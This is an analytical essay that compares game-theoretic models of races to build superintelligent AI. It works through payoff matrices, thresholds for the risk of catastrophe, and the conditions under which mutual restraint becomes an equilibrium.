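A developer gets W if it wins the race and keeps control of its AI, and L if its rival does. Both get D (for doom) if the winner's AI is misaligned and its makers lose control of it, which happens with probability *q*. If neither builds, both get 0. Papenhausen assumes that the winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so L = −W. If both build, each is equally likely to win, and the first ASI can defeat or prevent any other. In the examples below, W is 10, L is −10 and D is −90.

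| Payoff | Formula | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| R (both pause) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T (build, rival pauses) | (1 − *q*)W + *q*D | 5 | −10 |
| P (both build) | (1 − *q*)(W + L)/2 + *q*D | −4.5 | −18 |
| S (pause, rival builds) | (1 − *q*)L + *q*D | −14 | −26 |

When *q* is 5%, building is dominant, and both developers end up with −4.5 instead of the 0 they would get if both paused, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When *q* is 20%, a developer does better by pausing if its rival pauses (0 instead of −10) and by building if its rival builds (−18 instead of −26), so the game is a stag hunt.

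The game changes at the point where T equals R. By building alone, a developer gains W with probability 1 − *q* and loses |D|, the size of the doom payoff without its minus sign, with probability *q*. It breaks even when (1 − *q*)W = *q*|D|, which gives the crossover

q* = W / (W + |D|).

The crossover is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, as in the example, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen finds even the 99-to-1 ratio plausible, because doom means permanently losing control of the future and probably extinction. The essay is mainly a response to Hunter Ash, a commentator who wrote that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". By this formula, Ash's threshold applies only to someone who thinks doom is no worse than winning is good.

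Papenhausen also argues that the AI race is more like firing nuclear weapons than building them. Suppose building an arsenal lowers its owner's payoff by 1 but lets the owner take 2 from an unarmed rival. Then T, R, P and S are 1, 0, −1 and −2, and building arsenals is a prisoner's dilemma. Firing is different if the other side can always retaliate, though less strongly after being hit first. Papenhausen gives both sides 0 if neither fires, a lone attacker −2, a victim that didn't strike −5, and two attackers −4 each, which makes this a stag hunt. Papenhausen credits Katja Grace with making the point about AI earlier, though she has had trouble persuading people of it. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) doubts that going fast is good even for a selfish developer, but concedes that this is hard to believe of people who say they are racing.

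The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer how bad someone thinks doom is from the risk they will accept. Polborn retells the story of Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who had heard that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the ocean. Compton said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. If he was comparing a bomb with no bomb, he thought the end of the world about 330,000 times as bad as the bomb was good. The calculated risk was slightly below his limit, and the project continued. Polborn calls such precision pure fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model, and suggests perhaps 1% as a more realistic estimate. Estimates of *q* have the same problem, so two developers who agree on W and D can still have no reliable way to tell which side of the crossover they are on.

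Even well above the crossover, mutual safety is only one of two equilibria. With L = −W, a developer should pause if the probability that its rival will pause is greater than (1 − *q*)W / (*q*|D|). In the example, a developer that puts *q* at 12% must be 81% sure that its rival will pause, and one that puts *q* at 20% must be 44% sure. Pausing becomes risk-dominant when *q* is about 18%. Papenhausen says that, strictly speaking, a treaty in a stag hunt needs no enforcement, and that the hard part is verification and assurance. Near the crossover, verification and assurance are very hard because small doubts are enough to make both sides build.

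### When losing badly matters

L doesn't appear in the formula for the crossover because T and R don't depend on it. A developer can't lose the race if it builds alone or if it and its rival both pause. Papenhausen concludes that the fear of losing, which Ash stressed, can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

That's correct, but L still affects S and P, and therefore how much a developer must trust its rival before it is worth pausing. In the stag hunt with *q* at 20%, if losing is as bad as winning is good, a developer needs to be 44% sure that its rival will pause. That rises to 62% if losing is three times as bad, and to 80% if losing is as bad as doom. A government that dreads its rival's victory could therefore agree with Papenhausen about which game it is playing and still decide to build.

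*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, and describes the choice as "risk omnicide or lose". An official who sees the choice this way has already assumed that the rival will build, and is comparing P with S. Building is the better choice in that comparison for every *q* below 100%, since both outcomes carry the same risk of doom. A matrix also compares building with pausing when the rival is willing to pause, which the official has left out.

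Losing matters more when mutual safety means a careful race. Suppose two careful developers each have an even chance of winning, with a 5% risk of doom, and a hasty developer always beats a careful one. With W, L and D as before, R falls to −4.5, because caution no longer removes the risk, and the crossover rises from 10% to 14.5%. If losing is also as bad as doom, R falls to −42.5 and the crossover rises to 52.5%, close to the figure that Papenhausen rejects. Two careful developers still face an even chance of losing, so fear of losing gives each a reason to be hasty. Papenhausen's conclusion about L therefore holds for an agreement not to build ASI, but not for an agreement to build it carefully.

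### Deadlock and harmony

Papenhausen explains in footnotes when the other games appear. If losing is less bad than winning is good, the average of W and L is positive, and at a low enough *q* both developers prefer mutual building to mutual pausing, which makes the game a deadlock. With L = 0, the example is a deadlock below about 5.3%, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10%, and a stag hunt above that. It is also possible for only one developer to prefer mutual building. If L is −10 but one developer has a 70% chance of winning when both build, it prefers mutual building whenever *q* is below about 4.3%, while its weaker rival still prefers mutual pausing.

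The game is harmony only when *q* is 100%, and then only weakly, because a developer whose rival builds is doomed whatever it does. This result assumes that the first ASI makes all later ones harmless. Replying to a reader, Papenhausen notes that if the loser's misaligned AI could also cause doom, the game would be harmony across the whole upper range of probabilities.

The size of that range depends on how dangerous a misaligned AI is when it comes second. Suppose each developer's AI is misaligned with probability *q*, independently of the other's, and a misaligned AI that comes second still causes doom with probability *k*. If the other developer builds, pausing is the better choice when *q* exceeds W/(*k*|D|). If a misaligned AI is equally dangerous in either position (*k* = 1), the example is a stag hunt only when *q* is between 10% and about 11%, and harmony above that. If *k* is one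 half, harmony starts at about 22%. People who expect several ASIs to exist side by side, any of which could be fatal, therefore have a stronger argument for pausing alone than people who expect the first ASI to determine the outcome.

### How much is winning worth?

One reader objected that W could equal or exceed |D|. Doom kills everyone, but winning might let the victor use all the resources our civilisation can reach for whatever the victor values. If W equals |D|, the crossover is 50%, and if W is three times |D|, it is 75%. The reader doubted that real decision-makers think in these terms, but added that getting ASI soon could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives for a very long time. Papenhausen answered that most government decision-makers aren't taking life extension into account, but accepted that the heads of AI companies might.

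Nick Bostrom extends this reasoning in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. On this view, a payoff of 0 for mutual pausing is misleading, because nearly everyone alive today will die if nobody builds superintelligence.

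But a cure for ageing would probably help people on the losing side as well. If both developers get an extra benefit of 90 whenever the winner keeps control, and the rest of the example stays the same, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 80. The game is then a deadlock when *q* is below 50%, a prisoner's dilemma from there to about 53%, and a stag hunt above that. The benefit makes building attractive over a much wider range, but across almost all of the added range, an agreement to pause would leave both developers worse off by their own standards. Only a benefit that goes to the winner alone widens the prisoner's dilemma by much. A leader who says that racing is regrettable but unavoidable would have to point to a benefit of that kind rather than to the hope of curing diseases.

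The size of the shared benefit also depends on how long the pause lasts. A developer that pauses for three years gives up only three years of cures. For many of the parameter values he tries, Bostrom favors moving quickly until AGI is within reach and then pausing briefly.

### When developers disagree about the risk

Papenhausen argues that most of the people in charge take doom seriously enough for the stag hunt to apply to them. For mutual pausing to be an equilibrium, though, every developer has to be above its own crossover. Suppose W is 10, L is −10 and D is −90 for both developers, but one thinks *q* is 30% while the other thinks it is 5%, and each knows the other's view:

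| Payoff, by the developer's own estimate | Worried developer (*q* = 30%) | Confident developer (*q* = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| R (both pause) | 0 | 0 |
| T (build, rival pauses) | −20 | 5 |
| P (both build) | −27 | −4.5 |
| S (pause, rival builds) | −34 | −14 |

The lower estimate determines the outcome, as it did for the two countries in the previous section that disagreed about the harm. The confident developer builds whatever its rival does, and the worried one then builds too, because it prefers −27 to −34. Mutual building is the only equilibrium, although both developers would prefer mutual pausing and one of them puts the probability of being destroyed at 30%. The average of their estimates, 17.5%, is well above the crossover of 10%, but it does not affect the outcome.

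At its estimate of *q*, the worried developer needs only a 26% chance that its rival will pause to make pausing worthwhile. More alarming evidence would help if it raised the rival's estimate from 5% to above 10%, but it would change nothing if only the worried developer believed it.

Polborn proves a similar result in the model where the loosest restrictions set the danger for everyone. In any equilibrium where nobody randomises, all developers choose the same level of restrictions, even if they value winning differently. Whether a given level can last depends only on the developer who values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe. Polborn also shows that restrictions become looser as a technical advantage becomes more decisive. If the advantage is decisive enough, nobody keeps any restrictions, however little winning is worth compared with survival.

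This seems to contradict Papenhausen's result that a large enough |D| always makes mutual pausing an equilibrium. The results differ because Papenhausen's developer has to accept the whole risk *q* to build, while Polborn's can loosen its restrictions very slightly. That adds very little risk but, if the contest is decisive, greatly improves its chance of winning. Its rivals have the same reason to follow. Fear of catastrophe therefore protects an agreement with a clear limit, such as no ASI at all, better than one that lets developers loosen restrictions slightly.

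### Where the formal models divide

Five formal analyses of a race that risks catastrophe for everyone appear to conflict. Katzke and Futerman, who describe the race as a trust dilemma, find that self-interested states have reason to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find the same when losing control would be harmful enough, as do Fudenberg and Koh when the rate of disaster is high enough. But Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that no catastrophe is large enough to deter a race, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms race for a prize with negative expected value.

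They differ mainly in whether the other side can respond to one side's restraint with its own, or whether one side's restraint can at least reduce the danger by itself.

| Model | What happens if one side holds back | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman | The other can hold back too, and each can verify it | Mutual restraint is an equilibrium, and so is racing |
| Roussel and colleagues | It may still win, and then nobody suffers a catastrophe | Racing, either outcome, or restraint, as the cost of losing control rises |
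| Fudenberg and Koh | The other sees it and can respond, and a leader's pause lowers the risk | Racing, either outcome, or pacing, as the disaster rate rises |
| Tan | The other deploys anyway | Racing, whatever the size of the catastrophe |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The others go on racing, and their failure would ruin everyone | Racing at negative expected value in markets above a critical size |

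### Racing when the rival will go ahead anyway

Tan models two players who each decide when to deploy an AGI. The first to deploy, the leader, pays a deployment cost. If the AGI is safe, the leader wins the whole prize and the follower gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same loss. Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, the AGI is safe with probability 80%, and each player loses 600 if it is unsafe. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 120 − 10 = −50, and the follower's is −120.

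Leading has a negative expected payoff, but it is still 70 better than following. If the catastrophe costs 1,200 instead, the leader expects −170 and the follower −240, so the difference is still 70. Both positions carry the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it cancels when a player compares them. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. With a loss of 600, leading is better than following whenever the prize exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when the prize exceeds 162.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. A planner who counted both players' losses would want a prize of at least 312.5.

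The arithmetic is right, but it compares only first place with second place. The same numbers can be put in a matrix that also allows both players to wait. If both wait, each gets 0 (R). A player who deploys alone gets −50 (T), and one who waits while the other deploys gets −120 (S). If both try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first and expects −85 (P). This is a stag hunt, and mutual waiting is an equilibrium. The catastrophe cancels when P is compared with S, as it does for Papenhausen, but not when T is compared with R, because no one deploys if both wait.

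Tan says that he is modelling a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is the default, whereas players in the RAND paper choose before the race begins. He concludes that voluntary agreements to pause are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs, and that a limited AI disaster would not stop the race. Neither conclusion follows in a stag hunt, because an agreement can work by changing what the players expect of each other, and a disaster that raised their estimates of the risk could move them out of a prisoner's dilemma.

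Tan's pessimism has a better justification, which a one-shot matrix can't show. Tan assumes that time spent on safety research makes AGI safer, so deployment may eventually become worthwhile. If both players expect that to happen on a certain date, each would rather deploy the day before than come second. But if both expect that, each would rather deploy a day earlier still, and so on back to the point where leading is no better than following. In the older research on technology races that Tan builds on, this kind of competition pushes entry earlier until the leader has no advantage. A pause that lasts only until AGI is safe enough could unravel in the same way, unless the two sides agree in advance who will deploy it or how to share the gains.

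#### The Saviour's Trap

The loss from catastrophe doesn't cancel out if each player thinks its own AGI would be safer. In the example with a loss of 600, suppose a player believes its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%. Leading still gives it −50, but following now gives it −240, so the advantage of leading has risen from 70 to 190. Tan calls the extra 120 the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from catastrophe multiplied by the difference in safety, so players who think a catastrophe would be worse have a stronger reason to hurry. Even a difference of two percentage points is worth 12 here, which is more than the cost of deployment, so this player would rather lead than follow even if AGI were worth nothing.

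Both developers can believe that their own AI is safer than their rival's, although at least one of them must be wrong. In Papenhausen's matrix, with W still at 10, L at −10 and D at −90, a developer might put the risk at 20% for its own AI and 40% for its rival's. Building alone still gives it −10, less than the 0 it gets if both pause, so mutual pausing is still an equilibrium. But pausing while its rival builds now gives it −42 instead of −26, so it must be 62% confident that its rival will pause, up from 44%, before pausing is worthwhile. Believing that it is the more careful developer therefore gives it a reason to race only if it also doubts that its rival will pause.

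#### Firms that race towards a loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) why firms race even when the expected value of AGI is negative. Other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win. This argument again compares P with S, because it assumes that rivals race.

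Unlike Tan, they find that a firm that could convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety would lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them could end up better off. But the firms lack a way to make that promise believable.

Giving every firm more resources makes AGI arrive sooner in a market of any size, but the effect on the risk of doom also changes direction at the critical market size. Dziuda says that in markets with few firms, more resources may make development safer, because the firms can put resources into safety as well as speed. A general limit on resources could therefore increase the danger in markets with few firms and reduce it in larger ones.

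### Restraint that serves the state's own interest

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would have to get past three dangers in turn to win a race: great-power war, loss of control, and a concentration of power at home. The chances multiply, so a state with an 80% chance of getting past each danger (my figure, not theirs) would get past all three only 51% of the time. The total risk is therefore much higher than misalignment alone would suggest, which makes a stag hunt more likely. They think states could verify an agreement, because an ASI project would look very different from civilian uses of AI and would not be integrated into the rest of the economy.

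The third danger supports the argument least. A democracy may see the destruction of its institutions through victory as a disaster, but an authoritarian government may see greater power at home as a benefit of winning. For such a government only the first two dangers count, so its chance of success in the same illustration rises to 64%. As in the example of the worried and confident developers, whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium depends on the side with the smaller expected loss.

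Roussel and colleagues give exact thresholds for a model in which two states each choose to pause or race. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its ASI, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, while one that wins after pausing always keeps control. If the winner keeps control, it receives 1 and the loser receives 1 minus the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the winner loses control, both states lose C. The chance of winning depends on the gap between the states' capabilities, whether either races, and an uncertainty parameter that determines how closely the result follows capability.

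Their formulas give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Racing is dominant if C is below | Pausing is dominant if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The game is a stag hunt when C is between the two thresholds. In the first row, for example, C = 5 gives R = 0.50, T = 0.08, P = −0.33 and S = −0.43. If the outcome is less predictable or the winner's advantage is smaller, a state gains less by racing, so a smaller C is enough to make pausing worthwhile.

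Harmony is possible here because pausing doesn't take a state out of the race. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, one of the states wins even when both pause, so pausing means developing with full precautions, although they present their paper as a case for a moratorium. In the first row, a paused state still has an 18% chance of beating a racing one, and a large enough C makes that chance worth more than speed, as in the version of the RAND model where only an unsafe winner causes harm. If a moratorium stopped all work on ASI, a paused state would have no chance of winning, and the harmony would disappear. The uncertainty parameter measures how much luck matters, because somebody always wins in the model, though Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether anyone can build ASI.

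When one state is ahead, the two states start pausing at different values of C. With the settings in the first row and a capability lead of 0.2, the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. When C is below about 1.4, both race. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the other does, but the laggard races because that is its best chance of catching up. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". Above 3.6, the only equilibrium is for both to pause, whereas C would have to reach 8.9 to guarantee that result between two equally matched states. A clear lead can therefore make restraint easier, as long as the laggard also fears losing control.

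Roussel and colleagues accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, but they argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. This evidence shows growing concern but not where any government is relative to the thresholds. Most of it is also about how likely a disaster is, which the model fixes at 15%, rather than how bad it would be.

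### Restraint for the sake of profit

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms have less reason for restraint because they lose only future profits in a disaster. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves, advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. Let *g* be the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of full speed. A firm's profits grow at rate α when it advances at full speed and shrink at rate β when its rival does, with α greater than β.

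If both firms pace, each gives up some growth of its own but suffers less from its rival's progress, so its net sacrifice is (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races doesn't get that benefit, so it sacrifices (1 − *g*)α. These two amounts are the cutoffs that separate racing, coexistence and pacing. With α = 2, β = 1 and safety knowledge advancing at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At nine tenths of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. A disaster rate of 0.3 is below both cutoffs in the first case, which allows only racing, but above both in the second, where racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium.

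Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more if both race than if both pace, so they are in a deadlock and neither wants an agreement to pace. The public may strongly want one, because these payoffs exclude the harm a disaster would do to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about even some of that harm.

In the middle range, whether it makes sense for a firm to slow down first depends on what its rival will do next. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a disaster rate equivalent to 0.9, between cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, in which one firm has a small lead. If the rival will race forever, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 by racing throughout, relative to its initial rate of profit. The loss from slowing down is under 2%, but enough to make the leader race. If the rival will slow down once it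 has caught up, the leader does better by slowing down first, and both then stay at the safe pace.

This requires the rival's progress to be visible. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that keep new models internal before deploying them, so a firm that stops pacing can build a lead before its rival notices. With cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.75 above the safety threshold, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 0.27 units of time under their formula. At a disaster rate of 0.9, it can survive a delay of up to about 0.61, because a secret lead is worth less when it is more likely to end in disaster. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any delay because a firm has reason to pace even without the threat that its rival will start racing.

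## How do speed, safety costs and setbacks set the payoffs over a whole race?

Developers earn money and pay for precautions throughout the race. Han and colleagues calculate payoffs from this running income and expense, plus a prize at the end. In their model, the same shortcut and accident risk can produce different games, depending on how far off the prize is.

Two developers race towards supremacy in some area of AI. In each round they split a fixed market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer moves at speed 1, pays a safety cost *c* every round and finishes in *W* rounds. An unsafe developer skips this cost and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds. The first to finish wins the prize *B*, and they share it if they finish together.

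The setback risk, written *p* in this model, counts against this advantage. A developer that is unsafe in every round has probability *p* of losing everything it has earned, including the prize. One that is unsafe in half its rounds runs half that risk, and one that is always safe runs none. The full model also includes a chance that unsafe work is detected, which the calculations below omit unless noted.

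### A single round

Two developers working at the same speed each get half of *b*. If their speeds differ, the unsafe one takes *s*/(*s* + 1) of the market and the safe one 1/(*s* + 1). Han and colleagues mostly use *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5:

| Payoff for one round | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| R (both safe) | *b*/2 − *c* | 1 |
| T (unsafe against safe) | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | 2.4 |
| P (both unsafe) | *b*/2 | 2 |
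| S (safe against unsafe) | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* | 0.6 |

These are also the round payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and they make a deadlock. A developer that switches to unsafe gains 1.4 whatever its rival does, 1 from avoiding the safety cost and 0.4 from taking market share from the rival. When both switch, the gains in market share cancel, but each still saves the safety cost. Other numbers would give the same game, because P − R always equals *c*.

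Within a round, then, safety just lowers a developer's payoff, partly because buyers in the model reward only speed. Askell and colleagues, by contrast, count customers among the pressures that ordinarily keep products safe. Without that pressure in the model, only the risk of a setback can make two unsafe developers worse off than two safe ones.

### The whole race

Suppose each developer commits to being either safe or unsafe for the whole race. Han and colleagues measure each plan by its average payoff per round. Two safe developers share the prize *B* after *W* rounds, so each averages *B*/(2*W*) a round from the prize. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in *W*/*s* rounds, so it averages *sB*/*W* a round from the prize. The safe developer gets no prize but keeps its income from the rounds.

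The last column uses a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds and a setback risk of 50%.

| Payoff per round | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R | *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c* | 51 |
| T | (1 − *p*)[*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)] | 76.2 |
| P | (1 − *p*)[*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2] | 38.5 |
| S | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* | 0.6 |

Each round on its own is a deadlock, but the whole race is a prisoner's dilemma in which both developers end up with 38.5 instead of 51.

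The income from the rounds barely matters in this example. Han and colleagues call a race "early" when the prize, spread over the rounds, is much larger than *b*. Dropping the round income and counting in units of *B*/*W* leaves four simple payoffs:

R = 1/2, T = (1 − *p*)*s*, P = (1 − *p*)*s*/2 and S ≈ 0.

The safety cost *c* drops out because, in a short race for a big prize, the main disadvantage of precautions is that they are slow. Lowering *c* without making precautions faster would change almost nothing.

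### Where a short race changes from one game to another

Mutual safety is better than mutual unsafety when 1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, or *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. A developer facing a safe rival prefers to stay safe when 1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s*, or *p* > 1 − 1/(2*s*). Safe is risk-dominant when R + S > T + P, which here means 1/2 > 3(1 − *p*)*s*/2, or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* = 1.5, the thresholds for *p* are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.78.

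| Setback risk | Example | T, R, P, S | Game | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 0.2 | 1.20, 0.50, 0.60, 0 | Deadlock | Innovation |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.75, 0.50, 0.38, 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Dilemma |
| 0.67 to 0.78 | 0.7 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.23, 0 | Stag hunt, unsafe risk-dominant | Dilemma |
| Above 0.78 | 0.9 | 0.15, 0.50, 0.08, 0 | Stag hunt, safe risk-dominant | Compliance |

The zone names come from Han and colleagues, who derive the first and last thresholds and treat everything between them as a single "dilemma zone". The split at 0.67 is added here and follows directly from their payoffs. For any value of *s*, the prisoner's dilemma takes up three quarters of the dilemma zone and the stag hunt the rest.

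Han and colleagues recommend regulation throughout the dilemma zone. In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs do have to change, but in the stag hunt developers would choose safety if they trusted each other enough. To make that choice, a developer has to be 82% sure that its rival will be safe when the setback risk is 0.7, and 60% sure when it is 0.75.

Regulation could make a difference in the compliance zone, although they also say it would have no effect there because developers adopt safety anyway. Mutual unsafety is still an equilibrium at a setback risk of 0.9, because a lone safe developer is certain to lose the prize, while an unsafe one keeps a 10% chance of its share. Two developers who each expect the other to be unsafe will both be unsafe, and a rule could get them out of that equilibrium.

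A faster shortcut raises all three thresholds. If *s* goes from 1.5 to 2, they become 0.50, 0.75 and 0.83. Developers then choose unsafe development over a wider range of risks, but the width of the dilemma zone shrinks from 0.44 to 0.33 because its lower edge rises more than its upper edge. The deadlock below the zone, where both developers prefer racing, therefore makes up a larger share of the range in which they race.

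### Does finishing sooner make the prize bigger?

In these formulas, speed decides who wins and also makes the prize worth more, because a developer that finishes in 67 rounds divides the prize by 67 instead of 100. Two unsafe developers tie, just as two safe ones do, but before allowing for setbacks, each unsafe developer's payoff is 50% higher than each safe developer's.

The innovation zone in short races depends entirely on that second effect. If developers care about their final total, two unsafe developers get (1 − *p*)*B*/2 each and two safe ones get *B*/2 each, so mutual safety is better at any setback risk above zero. The other thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.67, the values the formulas give when *s* is 1.

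Averaging over rounds makes sense if a developer that finishes early can go straight into another race of the same kind, as a company releasing a series of ordinary products might. It makes less sense for supremacy, which a developer presumably wins once. Winning early still makes the prize worth more, but probably not 50% more. If the safe route takes five years and the unsafe one 40 months, and developers discount the future at 10% a year, getting the prize 20 months sooner makes it worth about 17% more. The deadlock then ends at a setback risk of about 0.15 instead of 0.33.

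*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* instead totals the payoffs over the whole race. The race lasts at least five rounds and has a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averages nine rounds. Both players race for the same number of rounds, and whoever has gone further wins a prize of 100. Two safe players can each expect 50 from the prize and 9 from the rounds, so R is 59. Before the setback risk is included, an unsafe player who beats a safe one gets T = 121.6, and two unsafe players get P = 68 each. A safe player who loses to an unsafe one gets 5.4.

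On these totals, the game is a deadlock up to a setback risk of 0.13, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 0.52, and a stag hunt up to 0.92. Above 0.92 it is a harmony game, because even the 5.4 from playing safe against an unsafe rival is worth more than a very small chance of keeping 68. The deadlock exists only because two unsafe players avoid nine rounds of safety costs, which is the difference between 68 and 59.

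*Humans Are More Diverse*, which uses the same two-player game, specifies that unsafe play can lead to a setback only for a player who wins or ties for first place. A player who was unsafe for the whole race and still came second would keep all the income from the rounds. This doesn't affect the table, because a player who is always unsafe never finishes behind.

The two plans also leave out a much less risky way to cheat. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 90%, a player who is unsafe once and safe in the other eight rounds has a setback risk of only 10%. Against a rival who is always safe, that one round gives the player a winning lead of half a step. The expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* finds that always being safe is never an equilibrium once players can open with an unsafe round and then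 copy their rival. As with the small safety cuts in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a table with only two plans makes mutual safety look more stable than it is, unless the rival can see the first unsafe round and respond.

### Why imitation favours the risk-dominant choice

Han and colleagues don't ask what a calculating developer would choose. They follow a population of 100 developers who race each other in pairs and sometimes copy one another. A developer with payoff *f* compares itself with another whose payoff is *f*′, and adopts the other's plan with probability

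1 / (1 + e^(−β(*f*′ − *f*))).

The number β sets how strongly payoffs affect whether one developer copies another. At zero, the chance of copying is one half regardless of payoffs. At high values, developers almost always copy someone more successful and almost never copy someone less successful. Occasionally, a developer tries a different plan at random.

If these experiments are rare, the population is nearly always all safe or all unsafe, and the long-run outcome depends on which state is easier to leave. Suppose one developer in an unsafe population turns safe. Its plan takes over only if it spreads to a second developer, then a third, and so on until everyone is safe. When a share *x* of the population is safe, a safe developer earns *x*R + (1 − *x*)S on average and an unsafe one earns *x*T + (1 − *x*)P. S and P have most of the weight in these averages early on, and R and T do towards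 the end. Over the whole process the four payoffs have equal weight, so a safe developer is more likely to convert an unsafe population than an unsafe developer is to convert a safe one if R + S exceeds T + P.

That is the test for risk dominance. It uses the same average whether a developer is unsure about a single rival or a population passes through every possible mixture of strategies.

The result doesn't depend on experiments being rare. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved for a wide class of copying processes that one condition decides which plan is more common, however strongly payoffs drive the copying and however often players experiment. In a population of *N*, safe is more common if

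(*N* − 2)R + *N*S > *N*T + (*N* − 2)P.

When *N*, the number of developers who learn from each other, is large, this is risk dominance again. The condition is harder to meet when *N* is small, which matters because few companies build the most advanced AI. In a short race with *s* = 1.5, still between two developers, the threshold for safety rises from 0.78 to 0.81 if ten developers watch and copy one another, and to 0.85 if five do. If only two do, the condition becomes S > T, and imitation never favours safety. The unsafe developer always does better than the safe rival it has just beaten, even if both did better when both were safe. Companies that judge themselves mainly against their closest competitor may be in this position.

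"More common" also refers to the very long run. In a population of 100 developers, all unsafe at first, with a setback risk of 0.9 (well inside the compliance zone), a prize of 10,000, 100 rounds and β = 0.1, safe developers earn more than unsafe ones only once there are at least 18 of them. By the formula that Han and colleagues use, a single developer who turns safe converts the whole population about once in 6,600 attempts. Safety eventually prevails because the reverse change is far less likely still, but a real industry that started out unsafe could remain so for as long as the outcome mattered.

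#### Developers who think ahead

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that this approach doesn't model strategic choices. They say it assumes instead that a kind of natural selection can weed out unsafe developers. Companies and governments look ahead, and they can threaten, bargain or wait in ways that a population of imitators can't.

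The objection has a limited effect on the thresholds. The first two, 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(2*s*), come from comparing payoffs and don't involve imitation. Only 1 − 1/(3*s*) needs a theory of how developers settle on one equilibrium, and Harsanyi and Selten's test gives the same threshold for players who reason. But imitation leaves out any response to a particular rival. In Stafford and Trager's own model, two states build up knowledge over time and react to each other. When the rewards for coming first are high, they can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small, a finding that a model of identical developers can't produce.

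Stafford and Trager add that deploying a new technology always carries some risk, whereas safe developers in this model run none. If a safe developer instead has a setback risk of *r*, R falls to (1 − *r*)/2, and the thresholds depend on how its chance of avoiding a setback compares with an unsafe developer's. With *r* = 0.1 and *s* = 1.5, the thresholds rise from 0.33, 0.67 and 0.78 to 0.40, 0.70 and 0.80. A developer has less reason to take precautions that only partly work, though the difference is small at this level of risk.

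### Longer races

As the race gets longer, the prize per round shrinks and the income from the rounds matters more. In a very long race the prize is negligible, leaving R = 1, S = 0.6, T = 2.4(1 − *p*) and P = 2(1 − *p*). In the table, the prize stays at 10,000 and only the number of rounds changes.

| Rounds | Deadlock below | Prisoner's dilemma up to | Safe risk-dominant above | Harmony above |
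|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| 2,500 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

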